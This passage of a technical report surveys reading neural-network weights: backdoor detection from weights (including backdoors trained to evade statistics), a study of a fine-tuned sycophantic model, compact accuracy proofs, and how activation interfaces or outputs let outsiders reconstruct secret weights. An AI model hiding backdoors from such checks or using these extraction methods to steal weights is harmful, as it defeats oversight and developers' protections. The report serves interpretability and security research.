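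*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) avoids retraining by giving formulas for the polynomial closest to a trained MLP or gated layer, assuming normally distributed inputs. Adversarial examples built from these approximations also fooled the original ReLU network, so the approximations captured some of its real behavior. But a quadratic approximation to one MLP layer of GPT-2 small would take about 1.8 billion numbers to write out in full, and each further degree multiplies this by 768, so the method is of little use if the best quadratic fits poorly. Activations in a real residual stream also may not be normally distributed.

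A gated layer can even be written exactly as a sum of polynomials, within limits. *CP-MLPs* (2026) assigns one tensor to each degree, built from at most one simple term per hidden unit. For Swish with $\beta = 1$, a unit's activation expands to

$$\mathrm{Swish}(g^\top x)\,(u^\top x) = \tfrac12 (g^\top x)(u^\top x) + \tfrac14 (g^\top x)^2 (u^\top x) - \tfrac1{48}(g^\top x)^4(u^\top x) + \dots$$

The leading term is half of what a bilinear unit would compute from the same weights, and it could serve as a first approximation when $g^\top x$ is small. The second term is as large as the first at $g^\top x = 2$, and the series does not converge beyond $\pi$.

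None of these works reports a large deployed model with bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say their method does not apply to most state-of-the-art architectures. The five open-weight models compared earlier all use an activation function and a softmax. Riggs doubts that developers would adopt tensor networks for their most capable models if the networks scaled much worse, for instance by 50%. Riggs thinks they are more likely to be used in smaller models built for a single task, where reliability matters more than breadth.

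## Testing a conclusion drawn from weights

A large entry in an expanded OV circuit means that a head would strongly affect a logit if it attended to a particular token, but the head may never attend to that token. A head that would raise a logit by 5 at full attention raises it by only 0.05 if its attention weight is 0.01, while a head that would raise it by 1 raises it by 0.6 if its attention weight is 0.6. Composition scores and weights between neurons also show only which connections are possible, and whether the model uses them depends on its inputs.

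*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tested conclusions that a language model drew from weights. Kundu trained three pairs of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. One model in each pair learned to give the correct answer, and the other learned to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Kundu then gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, the weights of both and asked it to identify the sycophantic model and locate the difference. Claude chose the right model in all six runs, because some of that model's late heads had OV circuits that copied answer labels such as "B" much more strongly. On 200 new prompts, however, those heads gave the user's suggestion about 8% of their attention, compared with 1% to 3% in the honest model. The difference was smaller than the 10 percentage points Kundu had required in advance. When Claude could also inspect attention patterns,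 it named heads in layers 11 and 12 instead, and all of them met this threshold. Kundu did not switch off the late heads, so they may still contribute to the copying.

### Rare inputs

A main reason to read weights is to cover unusual inputs. Weights and architecture together fully specify a network's behaviour on all possible inputs, as Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. An analyst who ignores every connection that ordinary text does not use can lose this coverage. For example, suppose someone has trained a backdoor into a model, so that it misbehaves only when a secret trigger appears. The connections behind the backdoor look unused on every text without the trigger, so the analyst will ignore them too.

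In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether a backdoor can be detected from weights without knowing its trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, an open language model, to answer questions about the weights of toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters. The toy transformers used for training had harmless defects such as dead neurons, but no backdoors. They combined Qwen's answers to 13 questions into an anomaly score. The table gives the probability that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

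| Type of backdoor | Total size of the weights | Statistic on value and output weights | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, trained to evade the statistics | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Weak backdoor that often fails | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The statistic on value and output weights works only if the backdoor passes through the attention head, which a trigger in the last position mostly bypasses. The language model is more consistent, but Kabra and colleagues concede that it responds to side effects of a backdoor rather than its mechanism. At the threshold that caught 94% of backdoors with a trigger in the first position, the language model also flagged 20% of clean models. If one model in 100 had such a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the flagged models would have one.

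The argument from rare inputs is partly right, because weights can contain signs of behaviour that no test has triggered, at least in very small models. But many connections are interference that no realistic input will activate, and a connection unused in tests could be either interference or a backdoor. The analyst can use the weights to list suspicious connections and construct inputs that should activate them, but has to run the model to find out whether they do. Even these tests may miss a backdoor. Kabra and colleagues cite cryptographic backdoors that no efficient search can trigger, and expect that detecting them would require an oracle that executes parts of the target model.

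### Five checks

The first check below needs the fewest resources and can use weights alone. Most of the others require running the model, and the last requires training new models.

| Check | False conclusion it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare with a randomly initialised model | Training created a pattern that is present without training |
| 2. Compare with random components of the same kind, layer and size | A component is special, although most others would give the same result |
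| 3. Predict behaviour on new inputs | The model uses a connection that it only permits |
| 4. Ablate the component | A component causes a behaviour that it only accompanies |
| 5. Repeat with other training seeds | An accident of one training run is a general property |

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Claude made an error that the first check would have caught. It read the weights of an image classifier trained on Japanese characters and concluded that the images were grey, because a filter's weights for red, green and blue never differed by more than 0.385, the largest gap that the default initialisation allows. The conclusion was right, but the evidence did not support it, since every untrained network stays within this limit, and so did two networks trained briefly on colour photographs. In another test, Claude read weights whose values had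 been scrambled within each array. It still claimed to see evidence of natural colour images, based on a property that 3 of 16 filters had before the scrambling and 2 of 16 had after it.

A random network is a weak baseline, because almost any trained component looks unusual next to it. Matched controls are a stricter test. In GPT-Neo, for instance, freezing random heads damaged copying nearly as much as freezing a group chosen by analyzing the weights.

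The same principle applies to edits. Kundu gave Claude the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tends to repeat itself until it reaches its token limit, and a limited number of practice runs. Claude changed 6,144 weights, and the model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose from 6.7% to 58.1%. Most of the edit made the word "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely. The edit also multiplied the final normalization gains by 0.68, which shrinks every logit and so makes sampling more random. That change alone raised the score to 20.9%, more than a quarter of the full gain, and accounted for nearly all of the gain on an instruction-following test.

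The third check works best if the analyst writes down the prediction before seeing any results, as Kundu did for the attention test. It also requires inputs that were not used to form the explanation. Most of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's successful explanations for single weights in dense models did not hold up reliably across new samples of text.

Ablation can show that a connection is present and active but makes no difference. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers. The attention scores in these models depend slightly on where in the sequence a number appears. Removing this dependence barely changed the average accuracy, which went from 99.92% to 99.93%. It is riskier to conclude that a component does nothing because removing it has no effect,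 since another component may take over its role, as apparently happens with the best-connected previous-token head in GPT-2 small. Ablation also tests the model only on the inputs that the analyst runs.

To repeat a finding across seeds, the analyst has to state it without relying on head numbers. Kundu's three character-level models each have one strong induction head in the last layer, but it is head 1 in one model, head 2 in another and head 3 in the third. Gross and colleagues interpreted a single model by hand, turned each observation into a measurable quantity, and computed that quantity for all 151 models.

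### Networks with a known answer

These checks can expose a wrong explanation but cannot show that an analyst has found everything in a network. Testing for completeness requires a network whose contents are already known. One way to make such a network is to write a program and compile it into transformer weights with Tracr, so that the program is the correct answer. A blog post, iter.ca's *weight oracles notes*, mentions research in which a model was trained to recover such programs from the weights, and proposes extending the idea by training many networks to follow known flow charts. Compiled weights lack the leftovers and interference that training produces, so success on them is weak evidence that a method works on trained models.

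Kabra and colleagues checked conclusions against a different known answer, the target network's own output. Their language model read the weights of a one-layer transformer with a width of 8 and had to predict which of ten classes the transformer would choose for a given input. When asked to simulate the MLP in one step, the language model stopped improving at 45% accuracy because it took a shortcut that ignored the MLP weights. A classifier that reads only the residual stream reaches 45.1%. The researchers then had the language model perform one matrix multiplication at a time, five per prediction, and left the nonlinear steps to ordinary code. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99%.

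Learning to simulate a network did not help the model detect backdoors in one. When Kabra and colleagues initialized the backdoor detector from the trained simulator, its overall score on the four types of backdoor fell from 0.81 to 0.73.

### General language models as readers

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could read the weights of small networks, printed as text, and work out what the networks had learned. They made one to four attempts at most tasks and reported no controls. Kundu repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, usually with three to five attempts per network, and added ten untrained networks as controls, all of which Claude recognized as untrained. The two studies used different networks, so the last two columns can't be used to rank the models.

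| Question | Weights | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra, as first reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Atari-style game does the network play? | 13,586 | 14 of 20 | 4 of 4 |
| Which simple control task does it perform? | about 1,500 | 13 of 40 | not tested |
| Which shape does it draw? | 28,000 | 9 of 15 | 3 of 3 |
| Which head copies repeated text? | 7.1 million | 15 of 15 | 3 of 3 |
| What language was it trained on? | 7.1 million | 5 of 15 | 6 of 6 |
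| Which of two models is sycophantic? | 100 million each | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

The result for copying heads is this report's best evidence for the methods it describes. Claude had only the middle layers of each model, without the embedding or unembedding, and could run code on the matrices but not run the model. Without any hint, it formed QK and OV products in all 15 runs and compared composition scores with random baselines. Kundu separately measured the heads' behaviour by running the full models. Every head that Claude named had a higher induction score than every head it left out.

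The weights gave a correct ranking but no clear cutoff. For two of the three models, Claude also named heads that barely behave as induction heads. In the model trained on Python code, it missed the strongest previous-token head, which is in layer 2, because it had concluded that such heads must be in layer 0.

Claude did poorly on questions about training data. It answered "English" in all 15 language runs, even though it had measured a much larger effective vocabulary in the Python model. For the control tasks, Kundu added unused inputs and outputs to give all the networks the same shape. The first shape accidentally matched a well-known task called LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 runs. Kundu's second shape turned out to match a different benchmark, which Claude named in 21 of 28 runs. Claude answered correctly in all seven runs where it noticed the unused inputs.

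*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* also found that Claude handled arithmetic on weights better than it identified what they represent. Claude had to read image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters without running any code. It correctly inferred that one network had trained for only three steps, using statistics that shrink by about a tenth with each step. In a classifier for CIFAR-10, a well-known photograph dataset, it found that the output weights separate vehicles from animals. When the outputs were renumbered, Claude still found the two groups, but it named the classes in their standard order and so got all nine pairs it interpreted wrong. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs, and labeled the output for trees "frog". Most of these tests ran only once, and none required Claude to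 calculate a network's output for a particular input, which would test more directly whether it can follow a computation through the layers.

A successful repair does not prove that the editor understood the network. Kundu gave Claude a network that never got a simulated car up a hill, and all five of Claude's edits raised the success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%. Each edit overrode what the network had learned with a textbook rule to push in the direction the car is already moving.

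### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues used weight analysis to prove guarantees about a transformer's accuracy over all its possible inputs. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head, a width of 32, and no MLP or normalization. The input is four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. That is few enough to run them all and compare the true accuracy with the accuracy a proof guarantees.

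The QK circuit gives larger numbers higher attention scores, almost regardless of the query. The score rises by about 1.24 for each step up, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. The OV circuit copies the attended number to the output. It copies the smallest numbers poorly, but these are rarely the largest of four.

A proof in this setting consists of a program that takes the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs. They wrote 102 versions, five of which appear below with averages over the 151 models.

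| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the circuits separately, with at most three different numbers per input | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst case within each circuit | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the QK circuit and the direct path by a few directions | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Also use cheaper bounds on the approximation errors | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

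The proof in the second row is about four million times shorter than running every input. It relies on a property of softmax attention. For example, the correct answer for the input 10, 20, 50, 30 is 50. The model must get this input right if it gets right every input that has 50 as its largest number, ends in 30, and has the remaining places filled with 50, 30 and either 10 or 20. The program therefore has to consider only combinations of three numbers. The number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so there would still be about 10¹⁴ for a vocabulary as large as GPT-2's.

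Shorter proofs avoid these combinations by bounding parts of the calculation separately, which makes the guarantee weaker:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\big[f(x,y)+g(y,z)\big]\;\ge\;\min_{x,y} f(x,y)+\min_{y,z} g(y,z)$$

The two minima on the right may occur at different values of $y$. Suppose $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 10 for one value of $y$, and $f$ is 10 and $g$ is 0 for the other. The true minimum of $f + g$ is 10, but the bound is 0. An analyst who knows that $g$ hardly depends on $z$ can add the average of $g$ over $z$ to $f$ before taking the minimum, which leaves only a small remainder to bound separately. This step raised the guarantee from 34.9% to the 70.2% in the table with about the same amount of computation.

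Proofs can measure how good an explanation is. Proofs that approximate the QK circuit by one direction gave better guarantees for models in which that direction dominates more strongly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate any mechanistic explanation, because a more accurate or simpler explanation makes for a better proof. In effect, a proof is an ablation that replaces everything unexplained with whatever would reduce the model's performance most.

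A guarantee of average accuracy does not rule out a backdoor. If the guaranteed accuracy is 95.3%, the model could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 inputs. A backdoor triggered by one particular number in first place would affect only 1.6% of inputs, well below the 4.7% that the model could get wrong.

The main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models is that unexplained errors accumulate. If 768 independent errors of size 0.01 add up, the total is typically about 0.28, but a proof has to allow for 7.68 unless the analyst can show that the errors do not align. Later layers can widen this gap. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a one-layer model. Approximating the complete QK product caused little error, but approximating each of its factors separately made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They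 also found no computationally efficient way to bound the OV circuit without multiplying out its matrices.

Later researchers extended compact proofs to transformers trained on modular addition and other group operations, and again obtained useful guarantees. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations gave better bounds there too, and describes the difficulty of writing the proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. It proposes building proofs on crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but share each feature across several layers. The paper analyzes an OV circuit but does not yet turn that analysis into a proof.

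*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automatic verification software to find circuits with guarantees that hold over a continuous range of inputs. Such software does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

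## Whether an activation API can replace the weights

Most checks on a conclusion drawn from weights require running the model. An activation API would let outside researchers run those checks without having the weights. If the API also returned the weight matrices, they could do the whole analysis remotely.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a working interface of this kind. NNsight is a library for writing experiments on a model's internals, and NDIF is a shared service that runs them on large models. NNsight exposes the inputs, outputs and gradients of every module in a network and lets users overwrite values during a run. In one example, setting three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B makes the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". NDIF saves researchers from needing their own hardware, but it doesn't have to keep any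 weights secret because the models it hosts have public weights. A developer with secret weights would need to know how much users could learn about them through the same interface.

Unless a source is cited, the counts and error estimates below are derived from the formulas in earlier sections.

### Solving for the matrices

Suppose the interface returns the normalized vectors that enter a head and the value vectors that the head computes from them. Put 768 of the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix $N$, and the matching value vectors as the columns of $V$. If the inputs are linearly independent, then

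$$V = W_V N \qquad\text{gives}\qquad W_V = V N^{-1}$$

GPT-2's value bias adds one unknown to each row of $W_V$, but centring removes one, so each row still has 768 unknowns. A single text of maximum length has 1,024 positions, so it could supply enough inputs to solve for them.

Users who can set inputs and request gradients need fewer runs, because $W_{OV}$ has rank 64. Let $A$ hold 64 random input vectors and $B$ hold 64 random combinations of the head's outputs. Forward runs with attention held fixed give $W_{OV}A$, gradients give $B^\top W_{OV}$, and together they determine the circuit:

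$$W_{OV} = (W_{OV}A)\,(B^\top W_{OV}A)^{-1}\,(B^\top W_{OV})$$

This takes 64 products in each direction. Without gradients, the analyst still needs 768 inputs, because each product after the 64th adds only 64 new numbers.

Attention scores work in much the same way. Each score is one number, $x_i^\top W_{QK} x_j/8$, so scoring 768 queries against 768 keys would fix all 589,824 entries of $W_{QK}$. Again, fewer measurements are needed because the matrix has rank 64. Scoring 64 of the queries against every key, and every query against 64 of the keys, gives 94,208 distinct scores, equal to the number of degrees of freedom in the circuit. For a rotary model, the analyst would also have to vary the distance between query and key.

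Many interfaces return attention weights and not scores. The softmax hides a constant for each query, but differences between scores survive it:

$$\log A_{ij} - \log A_{ik} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

If users can choose the keys freely, these differences cover every direction that the folded $W_{QK}$ reads, so nothing that affects attention is lost. Rounding is a bigger problem. In the standard 16-bit half-precision format, a position whose score is about 17 below the highest gets an attention weight of exactly zero, so its score cannot be recovered from that run.

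In an MLP layer, 768 inputs and their pre-activations determine $W_{in}$ for all 3,072 neurons. Finding $W_{out}$ takes 3,072 linearly independent vectors of neuron activations, plus one for the bias. GELU makes this possible, because without a nonlinearity the activations would stay within a subspace of about 768 dimensions. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) gives the same minimum, four times the model's width, for a system that exposes activations in shuffled order. The weights recovered from that system are also shuffled, but they compute the same function.

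The output of a bilinear layer along one direction is a quadratic form in 768 variables. Its symmetric interaction matrix $S$ has $768 \times 769/2 = 295{,}296$ independent entries, so 295,296 well-chosen evaluations are always enough to determine it. Each evaluation returns all 768 output coordinates, so the same inputs determine the interaction matrix for every direction. With gradients, 768 runs are enough for one direction, since the gradient of $x^\top S x$ is $2Sx$.

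### Why a sufficient interface discloses the weights

One run returns values from all layers, so these counts do not need to be summed across layers. Every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary has to appear at least once, which takes 50 texts of 1,024 tokens. Those texts contain more than 51,000 positions, far more than any layer requires. In exact arithmetic, an interface that returned every module's inputs and outputs could therefore reveal the whole model in 50 runs.

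The number of inputs needed grows with a model's width, not its total number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168, so 7,168 token positions would be enough for any matrix that reads the residual stream directly. Its experts require more tokens because each processes only some of them. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert would process one in 32, and collecting 7,168 inputs for one expert would take about 230,000 tokens.

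An interface that can fully replace the weights for static analysis also discloses them, because an auditor who can run arbitrary procedures and see all their output can assemble a copy. Casper and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability as possible under what they call de facto white-box access, and copying parameters as impossible. Both can be true only if something limits the results that leave the server. Charnock and colleagues recommend interfaces that support white-box tools without direct access to parameters, but they also warn that deeper access could help someone reverse-engineer a model. Withholding a direct download is a weak safeguard against such reverse-engineering.

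A limit on the volume of output is a stronger restriction. In GPT-2 small, a user needs at least 94,208 numbers to reconstruct an arbitrary OV circuit, and the QK and OV circuits of all 144 heads have 27 million degrees of freedom combined. An interface that returns a few hundred numbers per head cannot provide those circuits in full or support an analysis that depends on every entry.

### What outputs alone reveal

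Researchers who work on model extraction study how much of a network outsiders can reconstruct from its outputs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered small networks almost exactly. For one network that classified handwritten digits and had about 100,000 parameters, they recovered the weights with a maximum error of roughly $10^{-9}$, using about three million queries and less than an hour.

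Their method depends on the ReLU activation function. A ReLU network is linear except where a neuron's input crosses zero, and the change in slope there reveals that neuron's weights. Once the first layer is known, the same reasoning applies to the next. They also assumed that they knew the architecture, could choose any real-valued inputs and could see the complete outputs in 64-bit precision. They considered only the ReLU assumption fundamental.

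Later work made the method faster and relaxed some of these conditions. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced three techniques for recovering each neuron's sign, which make the running time polynomial in the number of neurons. It demonstrated sign recovery on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) used only the predicted class, without scores. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses attacks in which the layer sizes are unknown. All three papers concern ReLU networks, not transformers.

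Although language models accept tokens instead of arbitrary vectors and contain attention and normalization, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the unembedding matrix from commercial models. GPT-2 small, for example, computes its 50,257 logits from a vector of 768 numbers, so the logit vectors for all possible prompts lie in a space of at most 768 dimensions. Someone who collects enough of these logit vectors can compute the model's width and recover the unembedding matrix up to an unknown 768 × 768 transformation.

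Recovering the matrices from OpenAI's ada and babbage models cost $4 and $12 in queries. OpenAI confirmed the models' widths, which were 1,024 and 2,048. The entries of the recovered matrices had a typical error below 0.0007 after alignment with the originals. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Another possible defence is to add false dimensions, which Carlini and colleagues did to make GPT-2 small appear to have a width of 1,024.

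A matrix recovered up to an unknown transformation is of little use for static analysis, because an analyst could not multiply it by a $W_{OV}$ from the same model without knowing how the two bases relate. Part of the ambiguity is unavoidable, since the residual stream has no natural axes. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past the last layer.

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) considers complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. Physical measurements have not yet made it practical. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) studies power analysis, which infers weights from a chip's electricity use. The number of measurements needed seemed to grow exponentially with the number of layers, and current techniques are unlikely to scale to large transformers.

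Despite these failures, an activation API could still expose the weights. Recovering a deep layer from a model's outputs is hard because the layer's effects pass through many nonlinear layers first. If an API returns the inputs and outputs of each matrix, recovering the matrix becomes a matter of solving a linear system.

### Layer boundaries only

A developer could return the residual stream between layers and hide what happens inside them. The analyst would then see the summed output of all the heads in a layer, but not their attention patterns.

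In theory, keeping a single head's weights behind an API gives them little protection. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a head that returns one number, so a vector $v$ replaces the OV circuit. On an input of length one, all the head's attention goes to the only position, so the outputs reveal $v$. On an input of length two, the softmax becomes a sigmoid, which can be inverted, so each output gives a linear equation in the entries of $W_{QK}$. At GPT-2 small's width, this takes $768 + 768^2 = 590{,}592$ queries. For a head of rank $r$, the number falls to the order of $r$ times the width.

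Several heads are harder to recover than one. If two heads have the same QK circuit, they always attend to the same positions, and no query can show how much each contributes to their combined output. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) merges such heads and proves that exact answers determine everything else. The method repeats one token an increasing number of times, which dilutes the attention on another token at a different rate in each head. These different rates separate the combined response into one curve per head. For a layer with 12 heads and a width of 768, the formula gives 28,311,529 queries of up to 25 vectors each.

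The method needs extreme precision. With 180-digit arithmetic, it recovered every head in all the randomly generated models that Kim and Kim tested, up to eight heads and a width of 128. They then rounded only the answers to ordinary 64-bit numbers:

| Width | Heads | Models recovered, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 99 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |

The curves of different heads are so similar that a rounding error in a late digit can make them indistinguishable. A layer of GPT-2 small is far larger than any of the cases where this algorithm failed, so the algorithm would not recover it from values with realistic precision. Another algorithm might do better, particularly because a layer boundary returns 768 numbers per position instead of one.

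Adding attention patterns changes the result completely. With known attention weights, the summed output of a layer's heads is linear in the unknown matrices:

$$\sum_h W_{OV}^h\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}^h x_j\Big)$$

Each position then contributes a known vector of $12 \times 768 = 9{,}216$ numbers, so 9,216 sufficiently varied positions, or nine full-length texts, determine all 12 OV circuits. A developer who publishes attention patterns along with the inputs and outputs of each attention layer has therefore disclosed the OV circuits, even without returning any individual head's output.

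An MLP between the heads and the boundary is another obstacle. Both theoretical works remove this obstacle for simple models by subtracting the output for negated inputs, which works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$. GELU has the same property, but the biases in GPT-2 prevent the cancellation.

### Rounding, noise and directions that text rarely uses

Activations from ordinary prompts may hardly vary along some directions of the residual stream. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's final activations over 10,000 queries covered only 757 of the 768 possible directions at the model's default precision. In 64-bit arithmetic the activations covered all 768, but they varied far less along about a dozen directions than along the others.

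The effect on recovered weights follows from ordinary regression. Suppose each returned value has a random error of size $\tau$, and the inputs vary along some direction with a standard deviation of $s$. After $n$ positions, the error in the weights along that direction is about

$$\frac{\tau}{s\sqrt n}$$

If inputs vary 1,000 times less along one direction than along another, the analyst needs a million times as many positions to reach the same accuracy along that direction. Rounding errors behave similarly, except that repeating a prompt returns the same error, so the analyst has to use different prompts.

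Poor estimates along directions that ordinary text barely varies do little harm to predictions of behaviour on similar text. They matter more for static analysis, because a backdoor could respond to one of these directions, where the recovered matrix would be least reliable. Users who can set inputs avoid the problem by varying all directions equally.

Noise does more damage when the analyst has to invert a nonlinear function. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that approximate answers are enough for a single head, but the permitted error shrinks as the width and the square of a bound on the size of $W_{QK}$ grow. For a width of 768, a bound of 10, a target error of 0.1 and a smallest nonzero entry of 0.01 in $v$, their proof requires answers accurate to about $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$. Rounding a number near 1 to 32-bit floating point can introduce an error of $6 \times 10^{-8}$. The proof shows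 only that this accuracy is sufficient, so recovery might work with less precise answers.

An interface could also return only the activations of SAE features. If the developer publishes the feature directions, users can rebuild an approximate residual stream and use it in the calculations above. The part that the SAE fails to reproduce causes an error that depends systematically on the text, so more data may not remove it. If the directions stay secret, users can still switch features on and measure the effect on later features. They would obtain a table of connections between features but could not relate it to tokens or to particular entries of $W_{OV}$. The table would omit any feature that never became active in their experiments.

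### Estimates from random probes

Some summary statistics require far fewer numbers than the matrix they summarize. Let $z$ be a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. For any square matrix $M$,

$$\mathbb{E}[z^\top M z] = \mathrm{tr}\,M \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|Mz\|^2 = \|M\|_F^2$$

so averages over random probes estimate the trace and the Frobenius norm. With $m$ normally distributed probes, the standard error of the trace is $\sqrt{2/m}$ times the norm of the symmetric part of $M$. The table gives relative standard errors for two extreme kinds of head.

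| Probes | Trace, 64 equal positive eigenvalues (symmetric $M$) | Norm, 64 equal singular values | Norm, one dominant singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6% | 2.8% | 22% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2% |

The copying score is the trace of the expanded OV circuit divided by the sum of the magnitudes of its eigenvalues. An analyst can estimate the trace without random vectors by making the head attend to a sample of tokens and recording each token's effect on its own logit. A sample of 1,000 tokens gives the average diagonal entry with a standard error of about 3% of the entries' standard deviation. These probes do not provide the complete score because the denominator is neither a trace nor a Frobenius norm.

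Composition scores take more samples to estimate. For K-composition, a random query vector $y$ and a random input $z$ to the earlier head give one number, $y^\top W_{QK}' W_{OV} z$, whose average square is $\|W_{QK}' W_{OV}\|_F^2$. If both heads use 64 directions equally, the squared composition score varies by about 2% between randomly rotated heads. Reducing the sampling error to that level takes about 5,100 numbers per connection, plus those needed for the two norms in the denominator. This is practical for a few pairs of heads, but all 28,512 possible connections in GPT-2 small would require about 146 million numbers, more than five times the number of weights in the QK and OV circuits.

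Enough probes also reveal the weights, because every value of $y^\top W_{OV} z$ for known $y$ and $z$ gives a linear equation in the entries of $W_{OV}$. The low-rank method of Bhattamishra and colleagues recovers $W_{QK}$ from measurements of the same form. An interface that answers unlimited random probes therefore protects the circuit no better than one that returns value vectors.

### Behavioural substitutes

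Researchers can also measure a head's behaviour without examining its weight matrices. The usual induction score is measured on a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. It is the average attention a head gives, from each token in the repeat, to the position just after that token's first occurrence. Computing it requires attention weights but no model parameters. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, a researcher multiplies the head's output on a text by the unembedding, holding the final normalization fixed.

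Several of the works discussed earlier measured both kinds of quantity, which shows how closely they agree:

| Measured from weights | Measured by running the model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bento's ρ | Induction score | Correlation of −0.55 to −0.74 in four models |
| Heads that Claude identified as copying repeated text | Induction score | Every chosen head scored higher than every other head, in 15 of 15 runs |
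| Relation scores, Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens promoted with attention forced to the source word | Correlation of 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations |
| Copying, Pythia 12B | Tokens promoted | Correlation of 0.89 with forced attention, 0.60 with normal attention |
| Cosine above 0.5 between two neurons | Correlation of their activations | Median of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs |

Forcing attention gives results close to a reading of the OV circuit, because it removes the main influence of the text. With normal attention, the direct effect is what the head would write multiplied by how much it attends, so a low value does not show which of the two is small.

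Behaviour can be a better guide than weights to what a model does. In Kundu's test with the sycophantic model, the heads that Claude chose from weights alone missed the attention threshold. But a behavioural score measures only the behaviour it was designed for. In GPT-2 Medium, the five heads identified by their induction behaviour had little effect on copying by themselves, while the group that Wang found from composition scores was essential to it. The supporting heads in that group do not attend in the induction pattern, so an induction score would rank them low.

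### The least access for each analysis

In the table, level 1 access provides only outputs, level 2 adds reading activations, level 3 adds changing activations or taking gradients, and level 4 provides the weights themselves. "Disclosure" marks analyses that a level 2 or 3 interface can support only by revealing the matrices involved.

| Analysis | Least access | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
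| Model width, unembedding up to a change of basis | 1 | Full logit vectors, or enough partial outputs to rebuild them |
| Whether the model copies repeated text | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Induction score of a head | 2 | Attention weights on repeated random tokens |
| Direct effect of a head on the logits | 2 | The head's output and its projection onto the vocabulary |
| Training an SAE or transcoder | 2 | Many activations, or MLP inputs and outputs |
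| Ablating a head or neuron | 3 | Outputs after the change |
| Sum of an OV circuit's eigenvalues | 3 | Effects on a sample of tokens' own logits |
| Composition score for a few head pairs | 3 | Several thousand probe results per connection |
| Token lists for one MLP neuron | 3, with disclosure of that neuron | One gradient, the neuron's output direction and the vocabulary matrices |
| Copying score, singular vectors, search for relations | 4, or disclosure | The complete OV circuit |
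| Token table of a QK circuit | 4, or disclosure | The complete QK circuit and the embedding |
| Composition map of all heads | 4, or disclosure | All QK and OV circuits |
| Interaction matrices of a bilinear layer | 4, or disclosure | The layer's weights, or up to 295,296 evaluations |
| Parameter decomposition | 4, or disclosure | All weights, and many training runs on a copy |
| Compact proof of accuracy | 4 | Exact weights, or recovered weights with a proven error bound |

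The last row differs from the rows above because a proof has to hold for the actual model. Recovered weights may be accurate enough for a copying score, but a proof has to allow for the largest possible recovery error and for the possibility that the interface returned altered values.

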